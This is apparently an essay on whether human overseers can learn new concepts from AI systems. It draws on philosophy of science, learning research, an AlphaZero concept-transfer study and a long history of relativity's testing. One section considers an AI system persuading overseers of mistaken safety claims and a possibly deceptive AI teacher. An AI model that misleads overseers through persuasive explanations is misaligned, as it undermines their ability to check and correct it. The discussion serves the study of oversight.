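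Putnam argued that incommensurability is incoherent, because if Galileo's concepts were really incommensurable with ours, nobody could describe them at length, as Kuhn and Feyerabend did. Sankey (1991), in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*, replies that a person can understand a language without translating it, because translation is a relation between two languages and understanding involves only one. Children understand their first language this way, so an adult could understand a theory in the same way. Peter Achinstein had objected that scientists rarely need to learn a theory like that, because teachers explain most new terms in words their students already know. Sankey accepts that rival theorists share an everyday language and have to learn only a limited vocabulary directly. An overseer and an AI system that both use English are in the same position, so the overseer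 has much less to learn than someone learning a language from scratch.

People can accept a theory without learning to think in it. Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, describes physicists who met relativity or quantum mechanics in middle age and were convinced by it, but always used it like foreigners in a strange country. He adds that they could do so only because they could rely on natives, people who did think in the new theory. Bird attributes the difficulty to habit. Scientists learn a theory by working through example problems until they make certain inferences almost without noticing. Those who have worked longest with the old theory therefore have the most to unlearn, and a company might do better to choose overseers from a neighbouring field than to choose the most senior experts. Overseers who accepted a new theory but never learned to think in it would still have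 to rely on those who could, and at first these might only be AI systems.

### What learners have to change

Psychologists disagree about what makes a new concept hard to learn, and their accounts imply different ways of teaching an overseer.

Carey emphasises words that people learn before they understand them. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four" without knowing what the words mean. They learn the meaning of "one" first, and will hand over one toy when asked for one but grab a handful for any other number. They learn "two" some months later, then "three". It takes them a year or more to work out that each word in the list stands for one more than the word before. Carey calls the memorised list a *placeholder structure*, because children know how the words relate to each other before they know what the words stand for. She thinks scientists also build new concepts this way,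 starting from equations or diagrams they only partly understand.

Lance Rips and colleagues object that noticing this pattern could not by itself give a child the concept of number, because the pattern would fit equally well with numbers that eventually start again from one, like the hours on a clock. But the early stage that Carey describes is not in doubt, and adults may go through something similar. An overseer who uses an AI system's terms correctly may still be reciting them without understanding them. Teaching the terms one at a time would also help little if they get their meaning from each other.

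Chi thinks the hardest misconceptions to correct are those that put a concept in the wrong category. Many students think of electric current as a substance that a battery releases and a bulb uses up, but it is a process. Correcting their beliefs one by one achieves little, because they fit each correction into the wrong category. Chi therefore recommends teaching the right category first. James Slotta and Chi (2006) tested this in a small experiment, reported in *Helping Students Understand Challenging Topics in Science Through Ontology Training*. One group of students studied how large-scale patterns emerge from many small interactions, using examples such as a spreading gas. After then reading a text about electricity, they solved more electricity problems than students who had not had this preparation.

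This is encouraging for oversight because it suggests a fairly short lesson can help when it addresses the right obstacle. But the teacher has to know which category the learner is using, and experts themselves switch between categories. Ayush Gupta, David Hammer and Edward Redish (2010) point out in *The Case for Dynamic Models of Learners' Ontologies in Physics* that physicists often talk about the same quantity as a substance at one moment and a process the next.

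The education researcher Andrea diSessa doubts that beginners have a theory to replace. He thinks they have many small intuitions, such as "more effort gives more result" or "motion dies away", and that different situations bring different ones to mind. In one of his interviews, a university student correctly explained that after a ball leaves the hand, only gravity acts on it. When the interviewer asked what happened at the top of the throw, the student described an upward force that gravity had gradually overcome. On diSessa's account, an overseer will similarly master a new concept in some settings before others, and a few correct answers will be weak evidence that the overseer will judge the next case correctly.

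All three accounts may be right about some concepts. According to all three, learners are poor judges of how much they have learned. Bird cites Kuhn's observation that students often report understanding a textbook chapter perfectly but then cannot solve the problems at the end.

### How far learners get

In *Mental Models of the Earth* (1992), Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer interviewed 60 American schoolchildren, 20 each from the first, third and fifth grades. Because most children know they are supposed to say that the Earth is round, the interviewers also asked questions whose answers the children were unlikely to have memorised, such as where you would end up if you walked in a straight line for many days. Only 23 of the 60 consistently answered as if people live all over the surface of a sphere (3 first-graders, 8 third-graders and 12 fifth-graders). Another 12 seemed to picture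 a hollow ball with people living on a flat surface inside it. Eight seemed to believe in two Earths, a round one in the sky and a flat one where people live. Children in the last two groups could agree with an astronomer that the Earth is round, just as the four-year-old could agree with his mother about baby pigeons.

Other psychologists doubt that the children had such definite models. Gavin Nobes, Georgia Panagiotaki and colleagues asked children to choose between ready-made pictures and found little sign of hollow or double Earths. Vosniadou's side replies that showing children the right picture helps them to pick it. When Nobes and Panagiotaki gave adults a version of the original task, many also produced drawings and answers that looked naive, presumably because the questions confused them. Similarly, diSessa and colleagues (2004) repeated Vosniadou and a colleague's study of children's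 ideas about force, and could fit far fewer of the children to a consistent model. After years of work, specialists still disagree about whether an odd answer shows a different concept or a misunderstood question, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to test an overseer's understanding with a short interview.

The largest of the classic studies of adult learners is Richard Hake's (1998) *Interactive-Engagement versus Traditional Methods*. Hake collected results from 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students, most of whom had taken the Force Concept Inventory before and after the course. This multiple-choice test asks about everyday situations, and its wrong answers match common intuitions, such as the idea that a moving object needs a force to keep it going. Hake measured how much of the possible improvement each class achieved:

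*g* = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

The 14 courses that relied mainly on lectures had an average *g* of 0.23. The average was 0.48 in the 48 courses where students regularly worked on problems and discussed them with each other or the teacher. A class that scored 40% at the start would therefore score about 54% after lectures and 69% after interactive teaching. No course reached a *g* of 0.7.

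Teachers chose whether to send Hake their results, and students were not randomly assigned to courses, so enthusiastic teachers may account for some of the difference. A later analysis of published results from about 50,000 students, by Joshua Von Korff and colleagues (2016), confirmed that interactive courses do better. It is less certain what the test measures. Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller (1995) found that students' answers to different questions did not correlate as they would if each student either had or lacked a single Newtonian concept of force. This fits diSessa's account better than the others. Even so, Hake's figures suggest that a whole course, taught by people who fully understand the subject, typically closes less than half the gap. Overseers would be more expert and more motivated than first-year students, but they might have less time.

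People who learn a new concept seem to keep the old one as well. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel (2012), in *Scientific Knowledge Suppresses but Does Not Supplant Earlier Intuitions*, asked 150 undergraduates to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could. Intuition and science agree on some of the statements, such as "The Moon revolves around the Earth", but conflict on others, such as "The Earth revolves around the Sun". The students were slower and less accurate on the conflicting statements in all ten subjects tested, from astronomy to genetics.

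These students were not experts, but biology professors show a similar effect. Robert Goldberg and Sharon Thompson-Schill (2009) found that the professors took longer to classify plants as living things than to classify animals, decades after they had, in Carey's terms, merged the two. Sentences that conflict with intuition may also be harder to process for other reasons, so slower answers do not prove that a whole earlier theory survives. If it does, that partly helps, because Kuhn's bilingual needs both vocabularies. But the old theory can interfere with people's judgment when they hurry, which is a reason not to make overseers review AI claims under time pressure.

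### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In all these studies, the teachers already had the concept. The closest test of whether people can learn concepts that only a machine has comes from chess. AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from the program and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

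They began with positions in which AlphaZero clearly preferred one line of play to another. At each move *t*, the program's internal activity is a long list of numbers, *z⁺ₜ* for the preferred line and *z⁻ₜ* for the rejected one. The researchers looked for a set of weights, *v*, that satisfied

*v* · *z⁺ₜ* ≥ *v* · *z⁻ₜ* for every *t*

while keeping the weights as few and small as possible. In other words, *v* picks out something that AlphaZero's preferred line has more of at every step. They treated each *v* as a candidate concept, and then found other positions where the same *v* favoured the program's choice. Those positions served as examples of the concept.

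To find concepts that could be taught, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that at first agreed with the full program on fewer than 20% of the best moves. They trained it on examples of each concept and checked whether it improved on new examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. To select for novelty, they then tested whether they could reconstruct *v* more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in games between grandmasters. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original set.

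One surviving concept involves a quiet preparatory move. In one position, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn left Black's king slightly exposed, which made it worthwhile for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

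Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

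This is promising but weak evidence. Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, or who studied unrelated positions in between. They acknowledge that the lesson may only have prompted players to look for strange moves, though they think players this strong would need little prompting. The size of the gain is also less certain than reported. Schut and colleagues give an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts and fell on two, and players solved eleven more puzzles in total, which implies a standard error across concepts of at least about 0.3. Such a gain would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but less unlikely than the published figure suggests.

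The concepts also added to the players' knowledge without requiring any word they used to change its meaning. The grandmasters already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, and AlphaZero combined these ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. The study is therefore better evidence about openly new claims than about claims that change the meaning of familiar words.

An experiment with a control group found smaller gains. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes how Warren and colleagues used different kinds of explanation to teach people to predict the results of a standard formula for blood alcohol. On new cases, the control group was right 59.0% of the time, compared with 61.4% for people who had seen explanations of the causes and 63.6% for people who had seen how a different input would have changed the result. The participants were not experts and the formula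 was not new, so the comparison with grandmasters is loose. But the experiment does show that explanations may account for little of a good final score.

Go provides further evidence on a larger scale. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that surprised professionals. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, who examined 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021 and found that the quality of play rose after such programs appeared. Players had years to study the programs' games, far longer than the grandmasters had in the chess experiment. Some of the improvement may come from memorising good openings, which would not require new concepts.

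### New words for machine concepts

The chess players learned from examples alone, without a name for what they were learning. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people should coin words for machine concepts. A language model's idea of a good answer may differ from ours, so the paper suggests a separate term for it, such as "good-M". Researchers found a component of a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". The familiar name can lead people to assume that it represents exactly what they mean by sentiment.

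If developers followed this advice, some claims that use a familiar word in a changed sense would use a new word instead. An overseer who reads that a plan is "safe-M" will at least ask what that means, but might not notice that the meaning of "safe" had changed. Critics may reply that a long enough description in existing words would work as well. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such descriptions may exist but think they would be too cumbersome to reason with, as if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. Overseers would still have to learn the concept behind a new word, though, and somebody would have to notice that the meaning differs before coining the word.

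One might ask the AI system to define the word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this on Gemma-3-4B, a small language model. They added a new word to the model's vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent it, until using the word in a request produced the behaviour they wanted, such as replies one sentence long. They then asked the model what the word meant, and checked the definition by putting it in place of the word and measuring whether the model's behaviour changed in the same way. On average across seven simple concepts, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the intended behaviour, and the model's longer definitions closed 83%.

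Single-word synonyms did much worse. The model offered a bizarre synonym, "lack", for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Google's larger Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, also shortened its answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. A definition can therefore work on machines and still teach a person the wrong concept.

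Neither paper tested whether people learn anything from the new words. Some later work is even further from that question. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), for example, uses a coined word to control what a model learns during training, then removes the word before anyone uses the model.

### When the teacher is the party being judged

Suppose the AI system that designed the bridge teaches the engineers its concept of stability. After a week they apply the concept exactly as the system does, and they approve the bridge. Their agreement does not show whether they learned something or the system talked them into a mistake. The chess study also used agreement as its test, counting a puzzle as solved when the player chose AlphaZero's move. That was reasonable because AlphaZero had shown its strength by winning games, but a system that makes a new kind of safety claim may have no comparable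 record.

Kuhn's description of learning makes this more worrying. He writes that people slip into thinking in a new theory without deciding to, and later find that they have. An overseer might not notice when they stop assessing the system's assumptions and start sharing them.

Experiments on AI advice show that explanations can persuade people without informing them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI system's predictions relied more on the right ones than on the wrong ones. Persuasive explanations increased reliance on the wrong predictions at least as much as on the right ones, and did not make people's decisions more accurate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a helpful track record made AI advisers more persuasive but had no such effect for human advisers. The advantage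 of arguing for the truth was clearest for human advisers. An overseer who has learned ten sound concepts from an AI system may therefore trust the eleventh too readily. However, neither experiment tried to teach people a concept, and a long course might make them better at resisting bad arguments.

One reply is that people can learn a concept without accepting the theory it comes from. Kuhn learned to think like an Aristotelian without believing Aristotle's physics, and Priestley knew Lavoisier's chemistry well but rejected it until he died. Reviewers could test whether overseers have learned a concept in this way by asking the engineers to describe a bridge that meets the system's definition of stability but would still fall down. Engineers who have only absorbed the system's conclusion will find this hard, but those who have mastered the definition and keep in mind what a bridge is for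 may think of one that would fail in the wind.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes judging an AI system's teaching by what its students can do afterwards. The strongest test would be whether scientists can solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that they couldn't before. This works best if someone other than the teacher sets the problems, as with the Force Concept Inventory, which lecturers did not write to suit their own courses. It is a good test of whether a concept is useful, but a false theory can also teach people real skills. A student of Ptolemy, for example, could have learned to predict where Mars would appear. Overseers therefore still need tests of the particular claim they are being asked to accept.

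Researchers might also check an AI teacher by examining its internal workings. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want language models to act as tutors that track what a learner knows and introduce superhuman concepts step by step. They concede that this depends on a cooperative model and may not suit high-stakes decisions if the model might be deceptive. For such cases, they suggest that researchers question the model while altering its internal workings, then compare its explanations with what actually changed. This proposal is untested. The chess study avoided part of the risk of a deceptive teacher because researchers, rather than AlphaZero, chose what to teach. They took concepts from its internal activity and selected them by their own criteria, though they could not say exactly what the examples of a concept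 had in common.

The first people to learn a concept from an AI system are the most at risk of being misled, because they have nobody else to ask. Once a few of them understand it well enough to disagree with the system, they can teach others and write their own explanations. Physicists did this with special relativity. Einstein published the theory in 1905, and by 1911 students could learn it from a textbook by Max von Laue. Six years would be too long for a company that has to decide next month whether to deploy an AI system.

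## Mass and simultaneity: what a Newtonian judge could have checked

Students could learn relativity from a textbook by 1911, but some physicists judged the theory earlier. Walter Kaufmann, the first to discuss Einstein's 1905 paper in print, published measurements in 1905 and 1906 that seemed to refute it. He and his colleagues had learned Newton's and Maxwell's physics, so their work is a good test of how much of a concept-changing theory people can check in the old terms. They could test what relativity implied about mass with a magnet and a photographic plate. Einstein's claims about simultaneity were harder to test, and no measurement can settle one of them.

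### An electron at nine-tenths of the speed of light

A magnetic field bends the path of a moving electron into a circle. The radius of the circle is

*r* = *p* / (*eB*)

where *p* is the electron's momentum, *e* its charge and *B* the strength of the field. For Newton, momentum is *mv*, mass times velocity. In relativity, as Janssen and Mecklenburg (2004), in *Electromagnetic Models of the Electron*, set out, it is *γmv*, where *m* is the mass of the electron at rest, *c* is the speed of light and

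*γ* = 1 / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

At everyday speeds *γ* is almost exactly 1. At 0.9 of the speed of light, 1 − *v*²/*c*² is 0.19 and *γ* is about 2.29, so the circle should be about 2.29 times as wide as Newton's formula implies. In a field of 0.01 tesla, roughly that of a fridge magnet, the Newtonian radius is 15.3 centimetres and the relativistic radius is 35.2 centimetres, a difference anyone could measure with a ruler.

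The judge also has to know the electron's speed. *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* (Einstein, 1905) gives a way to find it by comparing how strongly electric and magnetic fields deflect the electron. If the two fields push in opposite directions, only electrons with a speed of *E*/*B* go straight, where *E* is the electric field strength. The electron's mass does not appear in that formula, so the judge can measure both the speed and the radius without deciding what "mass" means.

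This is fortunate, because Einstein and the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz used the word differently. Both gave a moving electron a "transverse mass", meaning its resistance to a sideways push. Lorentz's formula was *γm*, or 2.29 times the rest mass in this example. Einstein's was *γ*²*m*, or 5.26 times, because he measured the force with an imaginary spring balance that moved with the electron. A judge who compared the two figures would have thought the theories disagreed, but both theories imply a radius of 35.2 centimetres. Einstein warned that other definitions of force would give other masses, so people comparing theories of the electron should "proceed very cautiously".

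The test assumes that an electron's charge is the same at every speed. A Newtonian could have kept the mass constant and supposed instead that the charge falls to 44% of its usual value at 90% of the speed of light, which would produce the same circle. Few physicists wanted to do that, because the electrodynamics both sides accepted implied a constant charge.

### Kaufmann's verdict and its reversal

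By 1905 physicists no longer assumed an electron's mass was constant. A moving charge produces a field that resists changes in its motion, as if the charge had extra mass. Kaufmann (1901), in *The magnetic and electrical deflectability of the Bequerel rays*, asked whether the electron's mass was "real" or only "apparent", an effect of this field. The answer depended on the electron's shape. Max Abraham took the electron to be a rigid sphere. Lorentz thought it flattened as it moved, and Alfred Bucherer thought it flattened but kept its volume. Einstein did not need a model of the electron, because his formulas applied to any moving body.

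The main contest was therefore between Einstein and other physicists who also expected mass to change with speed. The table gives the radius each theory predicts for the electron in the example.

| Theory | Transverse mass, compared with mass at rest | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Newton, constant mass | 1 | 15.3 cm |
| Bucherer | 1.74 | 26.7 cm |
| Abraham | 1.82 | 27.9 cm |
| Lorentz and Einstein (using Lorentz's definition) | 2.29 | 35.2 cm |

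At half the speed of light, Abraham's and Lorentz's predictions for the electron's mass differ by only about 3%, so experimenters needed either very fast electrons or very precise measurements to tell them apart.

*Heuristics versus Norms* (Potters, 2019) describes Kaufmann's experiment. Kaufmann put a speck of radium bromide in an evacuated flask and let the electrons it emitted pass through a small opening onto a photographic plate. Without any fields, they made a dot. A magnetic field spread them into a straight line, and adding an electric field turned the line into a curve, because electrons of different speeds landed in different places. Kaufmann used the curve to work out how the ratio of charge to mass changed with speed.

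That calculation depended on theory. Abraham pointed out in 1902 that Kaufmann's first analysis relied on a faulty model of the electron and did not give the transverse mass. Kaufmann reanalysed the data, took new measurements and found a close fit with Abraham's theory. Kaufmann analysed the final and most careful series in three ways, and the Lorentz–Einstein formula fitted worst in all three. Kaufmann concluded that the attempt to base physics on the principle of relativity had failed.

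*Theory of Relativity*, an editors' essay in *The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein*, reports that Lorentz was disheartened. Max Planck went through the analysis and decided it was not a definitive refutation, and Wilhelm Röntgen, one of Germany's leading experimenters, reportedly thought the observations were not accurate enough. *The Collected Papers* notes that Einstein, replying in 1907, admitted that the deviations were systematic and well outside Kaufmann's margin of error. He said that only more varied data could show whether the experiment or the theory was at fault. But he gave the rival theories a rather small probability, because their assumptions about the moving electron did not come from any theory that also covered a wider range of phenomena.

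Bucherer repeated the test with a different arrangement, in which electric and magnetic fields at right angles selected electrons by their speed. Each theory can be used to convert a measurement on a moving electron into a value for its charge-to-mass ratio at rest, and the right theory should give the same value at every speed. In September 1908 Bucherer wrote to Einstein that these experiments had proved the relativity principle "beyond any doubt". The result went against his own interest. In *Die experimentelle Bestätigung des Relativitätsprinzips*, he recalls that when the work began, his own theory had fitted the data and Lorentz's had seemed refuted. He added in *Antwort auf die Kritik des Hrn. E. Bestelmeyer*, a reply to his critic Adolf Bestelmeyer, that he had not hoped to confirm relativity.

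Even so, other physicists seriously questioned Bucherer's results, and several experiments from 1910 onwards were inconclusive. According to The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, almost a decade passed before physicists had data that they generally accepted, and those data supported relativity. It cites measurements published in 1916 and 1917.

Historians disagree about how much the experiments mattered. Michel Janssen suspects that physicists mostly just claimed to rely on them and accepted the formula for theoretical reasons. Potters replies that experiments did play an important part, alongside theory. Either way, a judge who relied on the best measurement available in 1906 would have rejected the right theory.

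### What "mass" referred to

The width of the circle does not settle whether the electron's mass has increased. Newtonian physicists believed that a body has the same mass for every observer and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity. In relativity, no single quantity fits both beliefs. The *rest mass*, *m*, is the same for every observer, but the momentum is *γm* times the velocity, and *γm*, the *relativistic mass*, differs from one observer to another.

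Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that nothing about how Newton used the word "mass" determines whether it referred to rest mass or relativistic mass. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field concluded that the word "partially refers" to both. On this view, a Newtonian's statement is true if it is true on both readings, as "the Earth has more mass than the Moon" is. "An electron's mass stays the same as it speeds up" is true of rest mass and false of relativistic mass, so it is neither true nor false when a Newtonian says it. The Florentines' question about which vessel had the greater "degree of heat" had the same defect.

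Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, thinks that "mass" kept its reference. If a bag of five-gram coins weighs 51 grams, you conclude that it holds ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. Norton argues that "mass" is similar. Newtonian and relativistic physicists both use the word to mean the property that makes bodies resist acceleration, and their values for slow bodies such as the Moon differ by almost too little to measure. If there is no similar property that the word could refer to instead, the remaining disagreements do not affect its reference.

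This answers Kuhn, who held that the two kinds of mass differ even at low speeds, better than it answers Field. In these low-speed cases, relativistic mass and rest mass are distinct properties with almost equal values. Seen from the Earth, the Moon's relativistic mass exceeds its rest mass by about six parts in a trillion. No Newtonian could have noticed the difference, so nothing they said or did could have determined which of the two properties their word "mass" referred to.

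Physicists have argued about which quantity to call mass. In *The Concept of Mass*, a 1989 article in Physics Today, Lev Okun argued that there is only one mass, which does not depend on speed. Elsewhere, Okun explains that physicists may have kept relativistic mass because they wanted mass to still measure inertia and still add up when bodies are combined. Okun thinks mass can do neither. An electron at 0.9 of the speed of light resists a sideways push as if it had 2.29 times its rest mass, but a push from behind as if it had about 12 times, so no single number measures its inertia. *Photons, Clocks, Gravity and the Concept of Mass* points out that rest mass does not add up either. For example, two photons flying apart have mass as a pair, although neither has any individually.

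On the other side, the physicist Moses Fayngold argued in a 2009 mailing-list exchange, *velocity-dependent mass (or not)*, that an experimenter can measure relativistic mass as a mass in its own right. The experimenter sends a particle of known charge and speed through a known magnetic field and measures the radius of its circle. Both camps can therefore cite the same experiment. They even disagree about how to translate a letter in which Einstein discouraged the use of relativistic mass. In *On Relativistic Mass*, Petkov objects that the German word *daneben* means "besides", not "instead of" as in the version Okun relied on.

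Which quantity physicists call "mass" also affects how large the change of concept looks. Feyerabend counted "mass" among his incommensurable terms because it belongs to the body itself in classical physics but depends on the frame of reference (the measurer's state of motion) in relativity. That is true of relativistic mass. In Okun's usage, mass still belongs to the body itself, and relativity changes the formula for momentum instead. Two competent physicists who agree about every measurement might therefore give an overseer opposite answers about whether a fast electron gains mass.

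### How to tell whether distant events are simultaneous

Einstein (1920), in *Relativity*, asks readers to suppose that lightning has struck a railway embankment at two places far apart at the same moment. Most people will say they understand this, but when asked to explain what it means, they find that the answer is "not so easy as it appears at first sight".

In the 1905 paper, Einstein starts with what a person can establish on the spot. Someone standing beside a clock at A can say what it reads when something happens there, and someone at B can do the same with a clock at B. This gives a time for A and a time for B, but no way to compare them. Einstein supplies one by *defining* the time that light takes from A to B as equal to the time it takes from B to A. If light leaves A at *t*₁, reflects off a mirror at B when the clock there reads *t*₂, and returns to A at *t*₃, the clocks are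 synchronised when

*t*₂ − *t*₁ = *t*₃ − *t*₂

If B is 300 kilometres away, light takes two milliseconds to go there and back, so the clock at B should read one millisecond when the light arrives.

A Newtonian could follow every step of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conventionality of Simultaneity*, Augustine used something very similar in the *Confessions*, begun in 397, to argue against astrology. In his story, a messenger leaves each of two houses at the moment a child is born there. The messengers meet halfway, so the births were simultaneous, yet one child grew up rich and the other poor.

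The surprise comes from combining the definition with the principles that the laws of physics are the same for everyone in uniform motion and that light always travels at *c*, however its source moves. Einstein applies them to a rod of length *L* that moves lengthwise at speed *v*, with clocks at its ends that show the same time as the clocks on the ground. Light takes *L*/(*c* − *v*), by the ground clocks, to reach the front of the rod, which is moving away from it, and only *L*/(*c* + *v*) to return to the back. Observers travelling with the rod apply the same definition, which requires equal times in both directions, so they conclude that their clocks are not synchronised, although observers on the ground say that they are.

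### Two flashes 300 kilometres apart

Suppose lightning strikes a straight track at two points 300 kilometres apart, simultaneously by the ground clocks. A very long train is travelling east along the track at 0.6 times the speed of light, and each bolt also scorches the train. At that moment, by the ground clocks, one passenger is passing the midpoint between the strikes.

Measured from the ground, light covers 300 kilometres per millisecond and the passenger covers 180. The passenger is moving towards the eastern flash, so the gap of 150 kilometres closes at 480 kilometres per millisecond and the light arrives after 0.3125 milliseconds. Light from the west has to catch up and gains only 120 kilometres per millisecond, so it arrives after 1.25 milliseconds. Einstein's principles also imply that the passenger's watch runs at 0.8 times the rate of the ground clocks, so it shows 0.25 milliseconds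 when the first flash arrives and 1.00 when the second does.

The passenger later finds that the two scorch marks on the train are equally far from their seat. By Einstein's definition, light took equally long to arrive from each, so the eastern bolt struck 0.75 milliseconds before the western one. In general, if two events are simultaneous on the ground and a distance *d* apart along the direction of travel, they are *γvd*/*c*² apart in time for the moving observer. Here that is 1.25 × 0.6 × 1 millisecond.

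A Newtonian would accept every clock reading, except perhaps the slow watch's, but would tell the passenger to allow for the train's motion, because light from the east approached the train at 480 kilometres per millisecond and light from the west at only 120. This objection is coherent, and it shows that the real disagreement is about whether light has the same speed for the passenger as for people on the ground. Experiments bear on that question. Einstein opened his paper by mentioning the failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light.

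The two verdicts on the lightning bolts stop sounding contradictory once one speaker adds "by clocks on the ground" and the other adds "by clocks on the train". In Einstein's theory, leaving those words out is like saying "the bank is to the left of the church", which is true from only one side of the street.

Einstein found a similar hidden assumption in the concept of length. People can measure a moving rod by travelling with it and laying a ruler alongside, or by using clocks on the ground to mark where both ends are at one moment and then measuring between the marks. He remarks that physicists had tacitly assumed that both procedures give the same result. A judge who asks each side how it would measure length has a fair chance of noticing such an assumption, whereas asking each side whether its claim is true would only show that the two sides contradict each other.

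A judge can test some of the theory's claims about time by comparing clocks side by side. Einstein derived that a clock taken on a round trip will be slightly behind one that stayed at home. The clocks of 1905 were far too imprecise to show this, and physicists first flew atomic clocks around the world to check it in 1971. Einstein also predicted that a clock at the equator would run slower than one at a pole, by about a tenth of a microsecond a day. A judge with good enough clocks would have found no such difference at sea level, because gravity also affects clocks, in a way Einstein had not yet worked out, and its effect there cancels the one he predicted. The test would have exposed a gap in the theory, but the judge could easily have concluded that the whole idea was wrong.

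### The part that no measurement decides

When Einstein *defined* the two journeys of the light signal as equally long, he left open whether they really are. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued that there is no fact to discover. If light leaves A at *t*₁ and returns at *t*₃, its reflection at B could count as simultaneous with any moment at A given by

*t*₁ + *ε*(*t*₃ − *t*₁), with *ε* between 0 and 1

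Einstein chose *ε* = 1/2. With *ε* = 1/4, light would cover the 300 kilometres to B in half a millisecond, at 600,000 kilometres per second, and return at 200,000. The round trip would still take two milliseconds, and a single clock at A can measure only the round-trip time.

An obvious way to check is to synchronize two clocks at A and carry one slowly to B. The result agrees with Einstein's choice, and Brian Ellis and Peter Bowman argued in 1967 that it either refutes Reichenbach's claim or makes it trivial. Their critics replied that the procedure also relies on a convention, because it assumes that a slowly moving clock keeps the same time as one at rest. John Winnie rewrote special relativity for every value of *ε* and showed that clock transport is consistent with each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends checking any proposed measurement by describing the same experiment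 with the clocks reset and seeing which familiar law has changed its form. Journals still occasionally publish papers claiming to have measured the speed of light in one direction, and this method shows where they go wrong.

Grünbaum, Reichenbach's main ally, had argued that simultaneity is conventional because the facts about which events could influence each other do not determine it. Malament (1977), in *Causal Theories of Time and the Conventionality of Simultaneity*, proved that these facts do determine it once someone specifies an observer in uniform motion. Suppose that simultaneity must divide events into separate groups, must link at least one event in the observer's life with an event elsewhere, and must not make all events simultaneous. Then Einstein's version is the only one that can be defined from causal connections and the observer's path.

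Malament also proved that without an observer, causal connections define no simultaneity relation except the useless one that makes all events simultaneous. This makes the point about the flashes precise. A Newtonian who wants to know which events are really simultaneous, independently of any observer, cannot find the answer in the theory's causal structure.

Sarkar and Stachel (1999), in *Did Malament Prove the Non-Conventionality of Simultaneity*, object that the first proof assumes simultaneity would stay the same if the direction of time were reversed. Without that assumption, other definitions are possible, such as counting events as simultaneous if a given observer sees them at the same moment. Einstein considered that option in 1905 and rejected it because the answer would depend on where the observer stands. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but it makes no difference to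 any clock reading, so an overseer could predict experiments equally well without knowing which side was right.

### How physicists received the theory

The electron experiments could not favour Einstein's concept of simultaneity, because Lorentz's theory made the same predictions without it. Lorentz believed in an ether and in a true time shown by clocks at rest in the ether, although no experiment could reveal which clocks those were. According to Janssen and Mecklenburg, he held on to the ether until he died. In the early years many physicists did not distinguish the two theories. Kaufmann tested them as one, and Planck and even Einstein used a joint name for them. In 1907 Paul Ehrenfest described Einstein's theory as a reformulation of Lorentz's electrodynamics.

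Physicists had reasons to prefer Einstein's version, and they could understand some of them in the old terms. Moving a magnet towards a coil of wire produces the same current as moving the coil towards the magnet, but the standard theory explained the two cases differently, with an electric field driving the current only when the magnet moved. Einstein began the 1905 paper with this example, which needs no new concept of time. Seeing how his two principles removed the difference took more work.

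Specialists accepted relativity fairly quickly. Hermann Minkowski, Arnold Sommerfeld and Gustav Herglotz had all supported a rival programme that tried to reduce all of physics to electromagnetism, but by 1911 all three had helped to develop relativity. When Bucherer presented the new measurements in Cologne in 1908, Minkowski sarcastically praised the courage of those who still believed in the rigid electron. Laue's textbook appeared about five years before the measurements that the editors of Einstein's papers describe as generally accepted. Others took longer. When Einstein received the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics, the citation singled out his work on the photoelectric effect and did not mention relativity.

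### Which views the two episodes support

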